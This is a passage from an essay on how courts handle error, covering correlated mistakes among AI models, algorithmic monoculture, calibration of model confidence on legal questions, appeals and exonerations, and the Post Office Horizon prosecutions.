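Part of the overlap comes from flaws in the test. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, and one contained a mistake. The vote beat the average model by nearly ten points, but it fell far short of what independent voters of the same quality would have achieved.

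The pattern also appears outside Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 general multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

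More worryingly, they also found that accurate models made more similar errors than weak ones did, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If it continues, courts that each buy the best model available will see less and less variety in their models' errors.

Both AI models and people make forecasts, so we can compare their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

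The difference has a large effect on what a second and third opinion are worth. If three forecasters are equally noisy and each pair's errors have correlation r, then

noise squared of their average = noise squared of one forecaster × (1 + 2r) / 3

Averaging three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 removes only about 15% of the squared noise, while averaging three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 removes 53%. Judges may be less varied than forecasters, though, since they trained in the same law and read the same briefs.

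### When every court uses the same machine

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do damage even when nothing unusual happens.

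In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the same list. If that firm uses its own ranking instead, it assesses the remaining candidates independently, which can catch a mistake in the algorithm's list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human rankers and that each firm would choose for its own benefit, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

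The harm occurs only if the algorithm's advantage over people is limited. A nearly perfect list would still leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how bad the losses can get in a hiring market of this general kind and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Courts don't compete for defendants, so this result doesn't transfer to them directly, but the value of a fresh look does.

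A second worry is about individuals rather than averages. An employer who rejects good applicants for a silly reason does them limited harm, because they can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same software, they will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues call this systemic exclusion, citing earlier work on the concern by Creel and Hellman, among others. They simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Not all of that difference is unfair, since some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but using several models did not give everyone a second chance.

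Prisoners get something like a second chance when they apply for parole each year. Suppose the decision-maker is wrong about 20% of prisoners, and their circumstances don't change between hearings. A prisoner sees either a different judge each year, with independent errors, or the same model:

| After up to three yearly hearings | Different judges | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Of 1,000 who should go free, still in prison | 8 | 200 |
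| Of 1,000 who should stay, released | 488 | 200 |

With different judges, hardly anyone who deserves release stays in prison for long, while with one model the same 200 people lose every time. But as the second row shows, dangerous prisoners also get three chances to find a judge who misjudges them, and nearly half succeed. Repeated independent errors therefore protect prisoners more than they protect the public. Criminal law generally treats punishing the innocent as worse than freeing the guilty, so many people would accept some of that imbalance, but perhaps not this much.

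### A lottery with one judge

Most trials have one judge, so there are no other judges' votes to cancel out that judge's errors. If 1,000 defendants come before judges who each err 20% of the time, the court makes 200 errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. It doesn't help a wrongly jailed man that another judge would have released him. Appeal panels do vote, but only on cases that somebody appeals.

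When judges make mistakes independently, whether a defendant suffers from one depends on which judge he gets. This may be worse than a predictable mistake, which is easier to find. If a model wrongly jails everyone with an out-of-state address, a lawyer who compares enough cases can discover the pattern and challenge it for all of them. If forty judges each make a different mistake, each defendant has to challenge his own judge's mistake separately.

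Variety among judges offers some protection even without a vote. A party who finds wording that sways a court's only model can use it in every courtroom, whereas a trick that works on one judge may annoy the next. Unpredictability is useful here, but a court could get much of the same benefit by choosing at random among several good models, as long as the same trick didn't work on all of them.

### A thousand people who can refuse

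Suppose a governor wants more people in jail before trial. The county uses software that releases everyone with a risk score of 4 or less, so an official changes the 4 to a 3, and from the next morning everyone who scores a 4 stays in jail. If forty judges made these decisions instead, the governor would have to persuade, frighten or replace most of them, and any judge who refused could say why in public.

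Recent prosecutions of American protesters give some idea of the combined effect of individual refusals. The Los Angeles Times' *DOJ went after protesters for felony assault, but juries, judges were unconvinced* (2026) presents an Associated Press analysis of 102 people arrested for felony assault on federal officers during protests in four cities. Of these cases, 41% were dismissed and 34% ended in a plea to a lesser charge. A dozen went to trial, and none of those trials ended in a felony conviction. In 2024, by contrast, 82% of defendants in federal assault cases were convicted, at trial or by plea.

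Like trial jurors, some grand jurors refused. Prosecutors normally need a grand jury's approval to bring a federal felony charge. A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies the charge. According to MS NOW's *Not guilty verdict in ICE case sends stark message*, grand jurors in Washington declined three times to approve a felony charge against Sidney Reid, whom officers accused of injuring an FBI agent's hand. Prosecutors then charged her with a misdemeanour, which required no grand jury, and the trial jury acquitted her.

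These results may not involve nullification. Mary Fan, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told the Associated Press that they raise the question of whether prosecutors should have brought the charges at all. If the evidence was weak, the jurors were right, and an accurate machine that the government couldn't alter would have refused too. The cases therefore support having decision-makers whom prosecutors don't control, but they give little reason to prefer decision-makers who err.

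The protection also came late and had gaps. In Minnesota, prosecutors accused protesters of assault but later filed less serious charges in about 20 cases. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *After assault allegations, DOJ walks back charges against ICE protesters*, John Marti, a former acting US attorney there, said prosecutors seemed to lack strong evidence and to be trying to avoid grand juries. Reuters' *Trump’s DOJ charged hundreds with assaulting officers* counted at least 851 people charged with attacking or impeding federal officers. Of the completed cases, 31% ended in dismissal, compared with 8% of federal criminal cases in general. One defendant, Christian Garcia, said he had thrown an empty plastic bottle that the wind blew back at him. He spent three days in jail and lost both his jobs before prosecutors dropped the case.

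Governments also have ways of controlling judges. They appoint and pressure them, and some governments can dismiss them, as the Justice Department did with New York's most generous immigration judges. Jurors are harder to control, because they go home after one case and nobody knows in advance who the next twelve will be. But a government can take cases away from juries, and *That Ceaușescu moment* mentions threats of trials without juries in Britain. Independent officials also sometimes refuse orders they should follow. In the 1950s, some Southern judges used their independence to resist desegregation.

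A program might in some ways be easier to protect from interference than a judge. If a court publishes its code and every change to it, anyone can see that a 4 has become a 3, whereas a phone call to a judge may leave no trace. Poland's program for assigning cases is secret, so it lacks that safeguard. Even with full publication, someone other than the governor who ordered the change must have the power to reverse it.

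### A judge who never erred

Judges and jurors who never misread evidence or misjudged a risk could have the same discretion, differing values and freedom from orders. They could still knowingly undervalue the stolen goods at 39 shillings, or turn away a weak prosecution, so neither protection depends on fallibility. The argument from mercy therefore supports discretion, and the argument from dispersed power supports independence from whoever governs.

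Condorcet's calculation gives even less support to the idea that error itself protects people. Three judges who were always right would produce a correct majority every time, and diversity is valuable only because it limits the damage from mistakes. The calculation does support having several different minds decide a case, which most courts don't do.

Felt doubt is the exception, because a juror who couldn't be wrong about the facts would have no reason to hesitate over them. Chakravarti's argument therefore does need people to be fallible, but the defendant's protection comes from the jurors knowing that they are. Jurors who are just as likely to be wrong but feel certain give him no protection, and doubt that is equally strong in every case doesn't help them tell the innocent from the guilty.

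## Does knowing that one can be wrong make a judge more accurate?

Judges have long admired the self-doubt that Chakravarti wants jurors to feel. In his 1944 speech *The Spirit of Liberty*, the American judge Learned Hand described that spirit as one "not too sure that it is right". In 1650, Oliver Cromwell begged the leaders of the Scottish church to think it possible that they might be mistaken, but he was asking his opponents to doubt themselves, and his army defeated theirs at Dunbar a month later. Hand also had politics in mind; according to Judicature's *Learned Hand's Spirit of Liberty*, the spirit of faction troubled him. Neither statement is evidence that people who doubt themselves decide more accurately.

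Doubt alone can't make a judge more accurate. Suppose a judge knows that she gets 20 of every 100 bail cases wrong but has no idea which 20. If she reversed ten of her decisions at random, she would on average correct two and spoil eight, so she does best to leave them all alone. Doubt helps only if it is stronger in the cases she got wrong, because then she knows which files to reopen.

General doubt can still change decisions when the law demands near certainty. Suppose a judge convicts whenever she feels at least 95% sure, but is right only 80% of the time when she feels that way. If she learned to discount her confidence, she would acquit many of these defendants. Some guilty people would go free, and she would be no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. But she would be applying the 95% standard she previously thought she was applying.

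### How judges rate themselves

The magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, who lowered their awards after ruling on a hopeless motion, also tended to rate themselves too favourably when they compared their reversal rates with their colleagues'. Most people overrate themselves in this way. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes research in which people thought they were better drivers than average, and in which husbands' and wives' estimates of their own share of the housework typically added up to more than 100%.

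Judges are at least as generous when rating themselves on racial bias. Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, report that 35 of 36 judges in one group ranked themselves above the median judge at avoiding it. If they meant the median of their own group, at least 17 of them were wrong. The group was small, and the judges may have had different ideas of what avoiding bias involves, but these limitations can't easily account for such a lopsided result.

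Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the wider tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. One likely reason is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A judge who wonders whether she is biased examines her own thoughts, where she cannot detect an unconscious influence, but she judges her colleagues by their decisions, which may show a pattern.

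Judges can also underestimate bias in their colleagues. In an experiment that Wistrich and Rachlinski describe, administrative law judges decided how much to award a secretary for the anguish of being unfairly fired. The median award was $6,250. Other judges read the same file, except that the secretary mentioned that a plaintiff on a television court show had received $415,300. Their median award was $50,000. In a separate session, appellate judges all agreed that a court should not admit this testimony, but 87% said that admitting it would have been a harmless error. They seem to have assumed that a number everyone knows to be irrelevant would not affect the award.

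Feeling certain is also a poor guide to whether one is right. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is five. The problem seems easier to people who get it wrong than to people who get it right. Florida trial judges answered an average of 1.23 out of three such questions correctly. Even when researchers printed a hint that the answer was not 10 cents, a majority of undergraduates answered 10 cents.

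### What awareness changes

The best-known evidence that awareness of a bias can reduce it comes from basketball. In May 2007 the American media widely reported a study of National Basketball Association (NBA) games from 1991 to 2002, which had found that referees called more fouls against players when the officiating crew was of another race. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2013) found that the bias persisted from 2003 to 2006, but they found no bias from 2007 to 2010, after the publicity. The NBA said that it had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives, according to a Brookings summary of the research with the same title. Pope and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that individual referees learned of their bias and changed how they made calls.

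This is encouraging but not conclusive. All the referees could hear the news at the same time, so there was no comparable group of uninformed referees, and something else that changed around 2007 may have contributed. Referees also make many quick calls in front of cameras, while a judge may sentence only a few people a week. The content of the news probably mattered as well, because it described a particular error in the referees' own calls and which players it hurt, rather than only reminding them that everyone has biases.

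Judges, too, seem able to resist a bias they are watching for. In the experiment in which judges treated black and white defendants alike, described by Wistrich and Rachlinski, the case involved a fight in a school locker room, and about 80% of white judges convicted the defendant whatever his race. In an earlier study, white lay people who read the same materials convicted 90% of the time when the defendant was black and 70% when he was white. In a second test, the researchers only hinted at race, with words that flashed on a screen too briefly to read. Judges who more readily associated white faces with good words then chose harsher outcomes for young offenders. Many experiments with flashed words have failed to replicate, so the second result deserves little weight.

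Training on implicit bias usually gives judges a much more general message. It seldom tests the individual judge or analyses her past decisions, so she can easily conclude that only her colleagues are biased. Even a judge who accepts that she is biased learns only the direction of her bias, not its size, so she may correct for it too little or too much. Wistrich and Rachlinski also warn that monitoring oneself takes attention away from the case, and that pressure to be unprejudiced can backfire. In one study, people who had read statements about feeling guilty for being prejudiced showed more implicit bias.

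There is some evidence that a warning about implicit bias, with an instruction to resist it, helps mock jurors, and white listeners showed less bias on an association test after hearing a short mindfulness recording. But a better score on such a test does not necessarily mean fairer rulings, and Wistrich and Rachlinski consider the link between scores and decisions too weak to use the test in choosing judges.

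Telling people to "consider the opposite" has a better record. They have to imagine and explain a different outcome from the one they favour, and experiments have found that this reduces anchoring, hindsight bias and overconfidence. It may work because people tend to stop looking once they have one plausible explanation, and the exercise makes them look again. A judge about to jail the man in the invented bail case would have to explain why he might come to court. She might then ask why he missed the earlier date and hear about the hospital.

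Specific feedback on their own errors also seems to have helped the online workers who matched COMPAS's accuracy. Wistrich and Rachlinski suggest auditing each judge's bail and sentencing decisions for signs of bias, or having judges track their own decisions. The evidence favours precise information and exercises over general appeals to humility, though neither the referees nor the online workers were judges.

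Feedback can also mislead if it covers only one kind of error. A bail judge can learn of her mistaken releases but not of her needless jailings. If she corrects only the mistakes she hears about, she will jail more and more people. The mid-Atlantic judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues reacted this way to single cases of violent crime. An audit should therefore include estimates of needless jailing, and courts also need procedures that don't depend on a judge's humility.

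### Measuring a machine's confidence

*Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes Chief Justice John Roberts of the US Supreme Court, who has written that "any use of AI requires caution and humility". It also quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who says that we know surprisingly little about what mistakes legal AI systems make and how likely they are. A judge who followed Roberts's advice would therefore be cautious without knowing which answers to doubt.

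A model could help by stating how confident it is in each answer. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that the model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80%. Suppose a model answers ten legal questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points too confident |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points too cautious |

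The model's average confidence is 75% and it gets seven of the ten right, so it is overconfident by only five points. That average hides two large errors in opposite directions. Researchers therefore often use the expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gaps and weights each by its number of answers:

(5 × 30 + 5 × 20) / 10 = 25 points

A judge who checked only this model's less confident answers would find one mistake and miss two.

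Calibration isn't enough, either. A model that stated 70% for all ten answers would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check. Similarly, the judge knows that she gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, but not which ones.

Like people, language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions, including logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, and most were underconfident on easier ones. People show the same pattern, probably because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. If this holds for legal work, a model's confidence will be most inflated in difficult cases, where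 a judge most needs to know that the model could be wrong.

When models guessed how long a person would live and stated the chance of being close, those that reason before answering had a calibration error of about four points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models. But greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on general questions, some of them unanswerable, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The study used the Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and result. The penalty at 90% confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Several models scored worse than random guessing with correctly stated odds.

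### Confident errors in law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer AI products in early 2026 on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Each product had to give a verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 of the 60 cases (31.7%), Perplexity in nine (15.0%) and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in four (6.7%).

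All three struggled with ten problems in an area that a 2018 statute had changed. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The researchers suspect that the many older judgments in the training text outweigh the newer law, though they could not look inside the models to check. If so, the models made an error similar to that of the federal judges who applied an outdated rule to the car accident.

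The test may exaggerate the problem. The prompt told each model to act as a senior jurist and give a definite verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the models' stated confidence. Some of the law was also unsettled, because India's Supreme Court had withdrawn one of its rulings on the 2018 statute. A good lawyer would have pointed this out, but the prompt left the models little room to do so.

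In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether language models would decline to answer when every option was wrong. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from an American court opinion that cited an earlier case, with the description of the earlier ruling removed. The model had to choose the right description from five or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the right description with one from another case, so "none" was correct. On these, six ordinary language models still chose a description between 38% and 86% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and even a recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, chose a description 81% of the time.

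In a smaller pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When none of the descriptions was right but the model chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%, so a judge who relied on that number would have had almost no warning of the error.

Demir blames the way developers train and grade models. On an ordinary test, a random guess among five options has a 20% chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training rewards guessing. In court the incentives should be reversed, because a wrong citation can end up in a ruling, while answering "none" unnecessarily means someone spends a few minutes on research.

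But caution can also lead a model to reject right answers. Demir also tested four "decision models", a new type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description on 30% of the questions that had no right one, but it also answered "none" on 26% of the questions that did have one, compared with 4% for Gemini. Across the whole test, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices than Gemini where no description was right, but it wrongly answered "none" about 800 more times. Most of the models Demir tested were cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so the most capable models of 2026 may do better.

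### Can only people doubt themselves?

A machine can doubt itself, if doubt means a signal that is stronger when an answer is likely to be wrong. People sometimes defend human judges by saying that it cannot. When Demir's four decision models were given two questions, only one of which had a right description, they assigned a higher probability to "none" on the question without one between 73% and 89% of the time. Training can improve such signals quickly. Demir trained a small model for about 90 minutes to match Jev's probabilities. Its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 50 points to under three, though it still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

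These signals can also be unreliable. Demir cites an audit in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when the question came with no relevant information. Still, outsiders can find such faults by testing a model on thousands of questions. Judges don't attach percentages to their rulings, so we can't calculate their calibration in the same way or say whether their doubt tracks their errors better than a model's does.

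A judge's doubt may have one practical advantage, because she can act on it without being told to. If she feels uneasy about the man who missed court, she can ask his lawyer another question. A model's 60% confidence has no such effect unless someone has decided what should happen when confidence is that low. Demir tried one such rule, accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model chose the same one and otherwise sending the question to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions that people would have to check needlessly rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

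## How do courts turn the admission of error into a check?

Doubt is of little use in court unless someone has decided in advance what should follow from it. Criminal courts decided long ago that if jurors aren't sure of guilt, the defendant goes free. Appeals, written reasons, panels and bodies that reopen old cases are also based on the assumption that the people deciding will sometimes be wrong. They don't depend on any particular judge being humble, which matters because judges tend to rate themselves highly.

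### A standard of proof without a number

How sure a jury should be depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The formula that gave each bail judge's threshold for jail, D / (D + R), works here too. Count a wrongful conviction as a harm of k, in place of D, and a wrongful acquittal as a harm of 1, in place of R. If p is the probability that the defendant is guilty, convicting him does less harm than acquitting him when:

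p > k / (k + 1)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones, k is 10 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In most civil cases, a mistake against either side is equally bad, so k is 1 and the claimant only needs to be more likely right than wrong.

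The ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted depends on the evidence that reaches court as well as on the threshold, so the threshold does not guarantee a ratio of ten to one. If 1,000 defendants were each 95% likely to be guilty, courts applying the threshold would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and would free nobody.

Courts avoid putting a number on the proof needed to convict. English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Nevada overturned a conviction after the trial judge had put reasonable doubt at about seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten. It held that reasonable doubt is qualitative and that a number could lower the prosecution's burden, as seven and a half surely would have done. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, gave another reason in his 1971 article *Trial by Mathematics*. A court that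 told jurors to convict at 91% certainty would be announcing that it was willing to punish some people it thought might well be innocent.

That is a reason for tact, but the willingness exists whether or not anyone announces it. Without a stated number, each juror can also set a different threshold. When the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff asked American federal judges in the early 1980s to put a percentage on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the average was about 90%, close to Blackstone's figure, but some judges gave much lower ones. A better argument for silence is that people can't judge their own confidence accurately, so a juror told "91%" would be comparing a precise number with a vague feeling.

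### Appeals by people who know they were wronged

Having a second judge recheck every case would be expensive, and she might overturn more right decisions than wrong ones. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) how appeals can avoid these problems. The losing party often knows whether the court got it wrong. If an appeal costs money, and appeal judges are more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, the people who appeal will mainly be those who were wronged.

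Suppose a court decides 1,000 disputes worth $10,000 each and gets 100 wrong. Appeal judges reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see, but also 10% of the right ones. An appeal therefore gains $8,000 on average for a loser who was wronged and $1,000 for one who deserved to lose. If an appeal costs $3,000, only the losers who were wronged will appeal.

| | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
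|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of every case | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| Appeals at $3,000 each | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The appeal judges are equally skilled in the second and third rows. Reviewing every case leaves the court worse off than no review, while letting the losing parties choose which cases to appeal removes four fifths of the errors.

American baseball has tried a similar arrangement in which a machine decides the appeals. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) reports that human umpires miscall about 8% of balls and strikes, and that even opponents of the radar system that can replace them admit it is more accurate. In one version tested in the minor leagues, a human calls every pitch and each team can challenge a limited number. The limit works like Shavell's fee, since a team that challenges a correct call may not have a challenge left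 when it needs one.

Criminal appeals fit the model less well. A prisoner facing twenty years has reason to appeal even if he is guilty, especially if the state pays his lawyer. Others never appeal because they pleaded guilty. In Houston, prosecutors' own reviewers found that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory reported that the substances weren't illegal drugs. Many of them may not have known they were innocent. Similarly, the man in the invented bail case can't tell whether his risk score is wrong.

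Even a prisoner who knows he is innocent may be unable to get his conviction reversed. *Judging Innocence* (2008), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined the appeals of Americans whom DNA later cleared. Before the DNA results, courts had reversed 14% of the convictions for which he could find written decisions. That was statistically indistinguishable from the rate in similar rape and murder cases where no DNA had cleared anyone. Innocent prisoners were appealing, but the courts could not pick them out. Appeal judges look mainly for legal mistakes, and they seldom second-guess a jury about which witness to believe.

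Written reasons make mistakes of law easier to find, because the loser can point to the sentence that misstates a rule. Jurors give no reasons, so an appeal against their verdict usually has to attack something else, such as the judge's instructions. Appeal courts also sit in panels, which helps to the extent that the judges make their mistakes independently.

### What reversal rates leave out

US federal appeals courts reverse fewer than one in ten of the decisions they review, but that rate doesn't show how often trial judges are wrong. Most losing parties never appeal. Appeal judges also defer to the trial judge on many questions, so they can uphold a decision that was permissible but incorrect.

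Reversals become far more common when lawyers and judges examine cases more closely. In *A Broken System* (2000), James Liebman and colleagues studied American death sentences from 1973 to 1995, which can go through three rounds of review. Courts found serious error in 68% of the cases that completed the process. Capital trials may contain more mistakes than other trials, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in reversal rates.

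Courts sometimes acknowledge an error but let the conviction stand because they think the error did not affect the result. Lawyers call this harmless error. Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026) reports a count by the Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation. The centre found that prosecutors' misconduct led to a reversal or an exoneration in more than 6.3% of the death sentences American courts have imposed since 1972. It considers this an undercount, partly because courts often dismiss proven misconduct as harmless. Garrett found that judges had done this in the cases of people who later proved innocent, reasoning that the evidence of their guilt was strong.

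These gaps matter for plans to grade machines. Hasday suggests that a robot judge could be considered more accurate than trial judges if its decisions matched those of appeal judges more often than trial judges' decisions do. This would give researchers a measure of accuracy in areas of law where they have none. The test is reasonable for questions of law, which appeal courts have the authority to settle. But on questions of fact, a program could match the appeal courts perfectly and still uphold the convictions of the innocent people in Garrett's study.

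### Reopening cases

Some errors come to light only years after the last appeal. By December 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations, which three American universities run, had counted 3,754 exonerations since 1989, and the exonerees had lost more than 34,924 years in total. By April 2026 it had found 97 exonerations for 2025, according to extracts from its annual report in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). That is the lowest yearly total in any of its annual reports since 2013. The 2025 total will grow as the Registry learns of more cases, and past totals have risen and fallen with groups of drug cases from a single city, so the drop isn't evidence that courts have become more accurate.

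The causes of these errors explain why so few came out at trial. Levy (2026), in *National Registry*, quotes the report's finding that officials had committed misconduct in 70 of the 97 cases. In 55, someone had failed to give the defence evidence that helped the accused, so even a careful jury could not have weighed it.

Nobody knows how many wrongful convictions remain. The best estimate is for death sentences, because lawyers examine those cases most closely. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) found that 1.6% of people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004 had been exonerated. But most of those sentenced had left death row, often for a life sentence, after which few people kept working on their cases. The researchers calculated that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution and continued to receive the attention it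 brings. If that is right, fewer than half of the innocent people sentenced to death in that period had been exonerated.

England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a public body for this work, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which opened in 1997 after a series of notorious wrongful convictions. It can obtain documents, order scientific tests and send a case back to the appeal court if it finds a "real possibility" that the court will overturn the conviction. Over its history it has referred about 3% of applications, and roughly two thirds of those appeals have succeeded, so about 2% of applications have led to a successful appeal. The high success rate among referred cases could mean that the Commission chooses well or that it is too cautious. Its test encourages caution because the Commission has to predict what the appeal judges will do instead of asking whether the applicant is innocent.

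The case of Andrew Malkinson suggests that the Criminal Cases Review Commission was too cautious. In 2004 a jury in Manchester convicted him of rape by ten votes to two, although no DNA linked him to the crime. In 2007 scientists found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. Malkinson applied to the Commission, which turned him down in 2012 without ordering further DNA tests, and again in 2020. Appeal, a small charity, then arranged new testing, and the results pointed to another man. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in July 2023. Malkinson had spent 17 years in prison, about ten of them beyond his minimum term because he would not say he was guilty. Chris Henley, a barrister who reviewed the Commission's handling of the case, concluded that the Commission could have brought about his exoneration almost ten years earlier.

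Cook County has an active conviction review unit and more exonerations than any other American county. The unit rejected the case of Kevin Jackson, who had been sentenced to 45 years for murder on the word of witnesses who later took it back. CBS News' *Wrongfully convicted Chicago man realizes dream now that he's freed from prison* reports that an appeal court found that any reasonable review would have shown his convictions rested on coerced and false statements. Reviewers who turn away hundreds of hopeless applications may come to expect the next one to be hopeless too. Both men cleared their names because their lawyers kept working after the official reviewers had stopped.

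### Why courts stop looking

Every review could be wrong, so a legal system that never stopped checking would never decide anything. Lawyers use the term "finality" for the point at which a judgment can no longer be reopened. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote of his court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final", and that a still higher court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

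Jackson was arguing for fewer reviews, though people often quote the remark as a confession of modesty. Prisoners were flooding the federal courts with petitions, and he feared that judges searching through so many worthless ones would miss the few that deserved attention. There are other reasons to limit reviews. Victims want the case to end, and people rearrange their lives around a judgment. Witnesses also forget, so a second trial twenty years later may be less accurate than the first.

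The last reason fails for some evidence, such as DNA, which can stay usable for years if stored properly, and tests have improved. Yet Davis Vanguard's *DNA Testing Leads to over 600 Exonerations, but Barriers Still Exist* (2026) reports that nearly half of American states have procedural barriers for prisoners who want a test. Many set a short deadline after conviction, which can exclude people whose trials took place before the test existed. Others may refuse prisoners who pleaded guilty, though in more than 300 Innocence Project cases, 11% of the clients cleared by DNA had pleaded guilty. Fading memories can't justify such deadlines. Finality is easier to defend where no new evidence could settle the matter, as with the length of a sentence.

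### The Post Office and its computer

English courts had nearly all of these devices when they convicted hundreds of people on the evidence of a faulty accounting program. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system for its branches from the company that became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office treated them as liable for missing money. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else had the problem. Many covered the apparent shortfalls from their savings. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, took others to court for theft, fraud or false accounting.

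Until 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly explains that this requirement, in section 69 of a 1984 act, was replaced by a presumption after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the change. Courts would now assume that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports that the Post Office had told the Law Commission in 1995 that prosecutions would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

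There were sensible arguments for the presumption. Almost every trial now involves a computer, and making the prosecution call an expert to vouch for each cash machine would waste a great deal of time. In principle, defendants could also challenge the presumption. But to do so, a sub-postmaster needed records of the system's faults, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

At her 2010 trial for stealing about £74,000, Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, blamed the Horizon accounting system. Her lawyers asked for fuller records of its faults, but the trial went ahead without them. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that the same engineer had known of faults and had not told the courts. Convicted sub-postmasters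 did not see that advice until 2020.

The presumption that the software is right lets jurors convict when the chance of guilt is well below 91%, even if they believe they are applying that threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 branches show a large shortfall. In 60 the sub-postmaster has taken the money, and in 40 the software has made a mistake. Jurors who knew this would put the chance of guilt at 60% on the shortfall alone and would acquit. Jurors who have to assume that the software is right will conclude that the money has really gone, and the obvious suspect is the sub-postmaster, who has the key to the safe. They may feel 99% sure and believe they are applying a very strict standard. The shortfall alone would justify a conviction at 91% only if fewer than one in eleven shortfalls were false, and nobody had asked the Post Office to show that.

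People were in the loop at every stage, as investigators, prosecutors, magistrates, judges and jurors, but the law required them to start by trusting the machine, so they doubted the accused instead. Many defendants also pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, so no jury heard about Horizon in their cases. Each court saw only one branch at a time, so none was in a position to ask why so many people with no criminal record had apparently started stealing.

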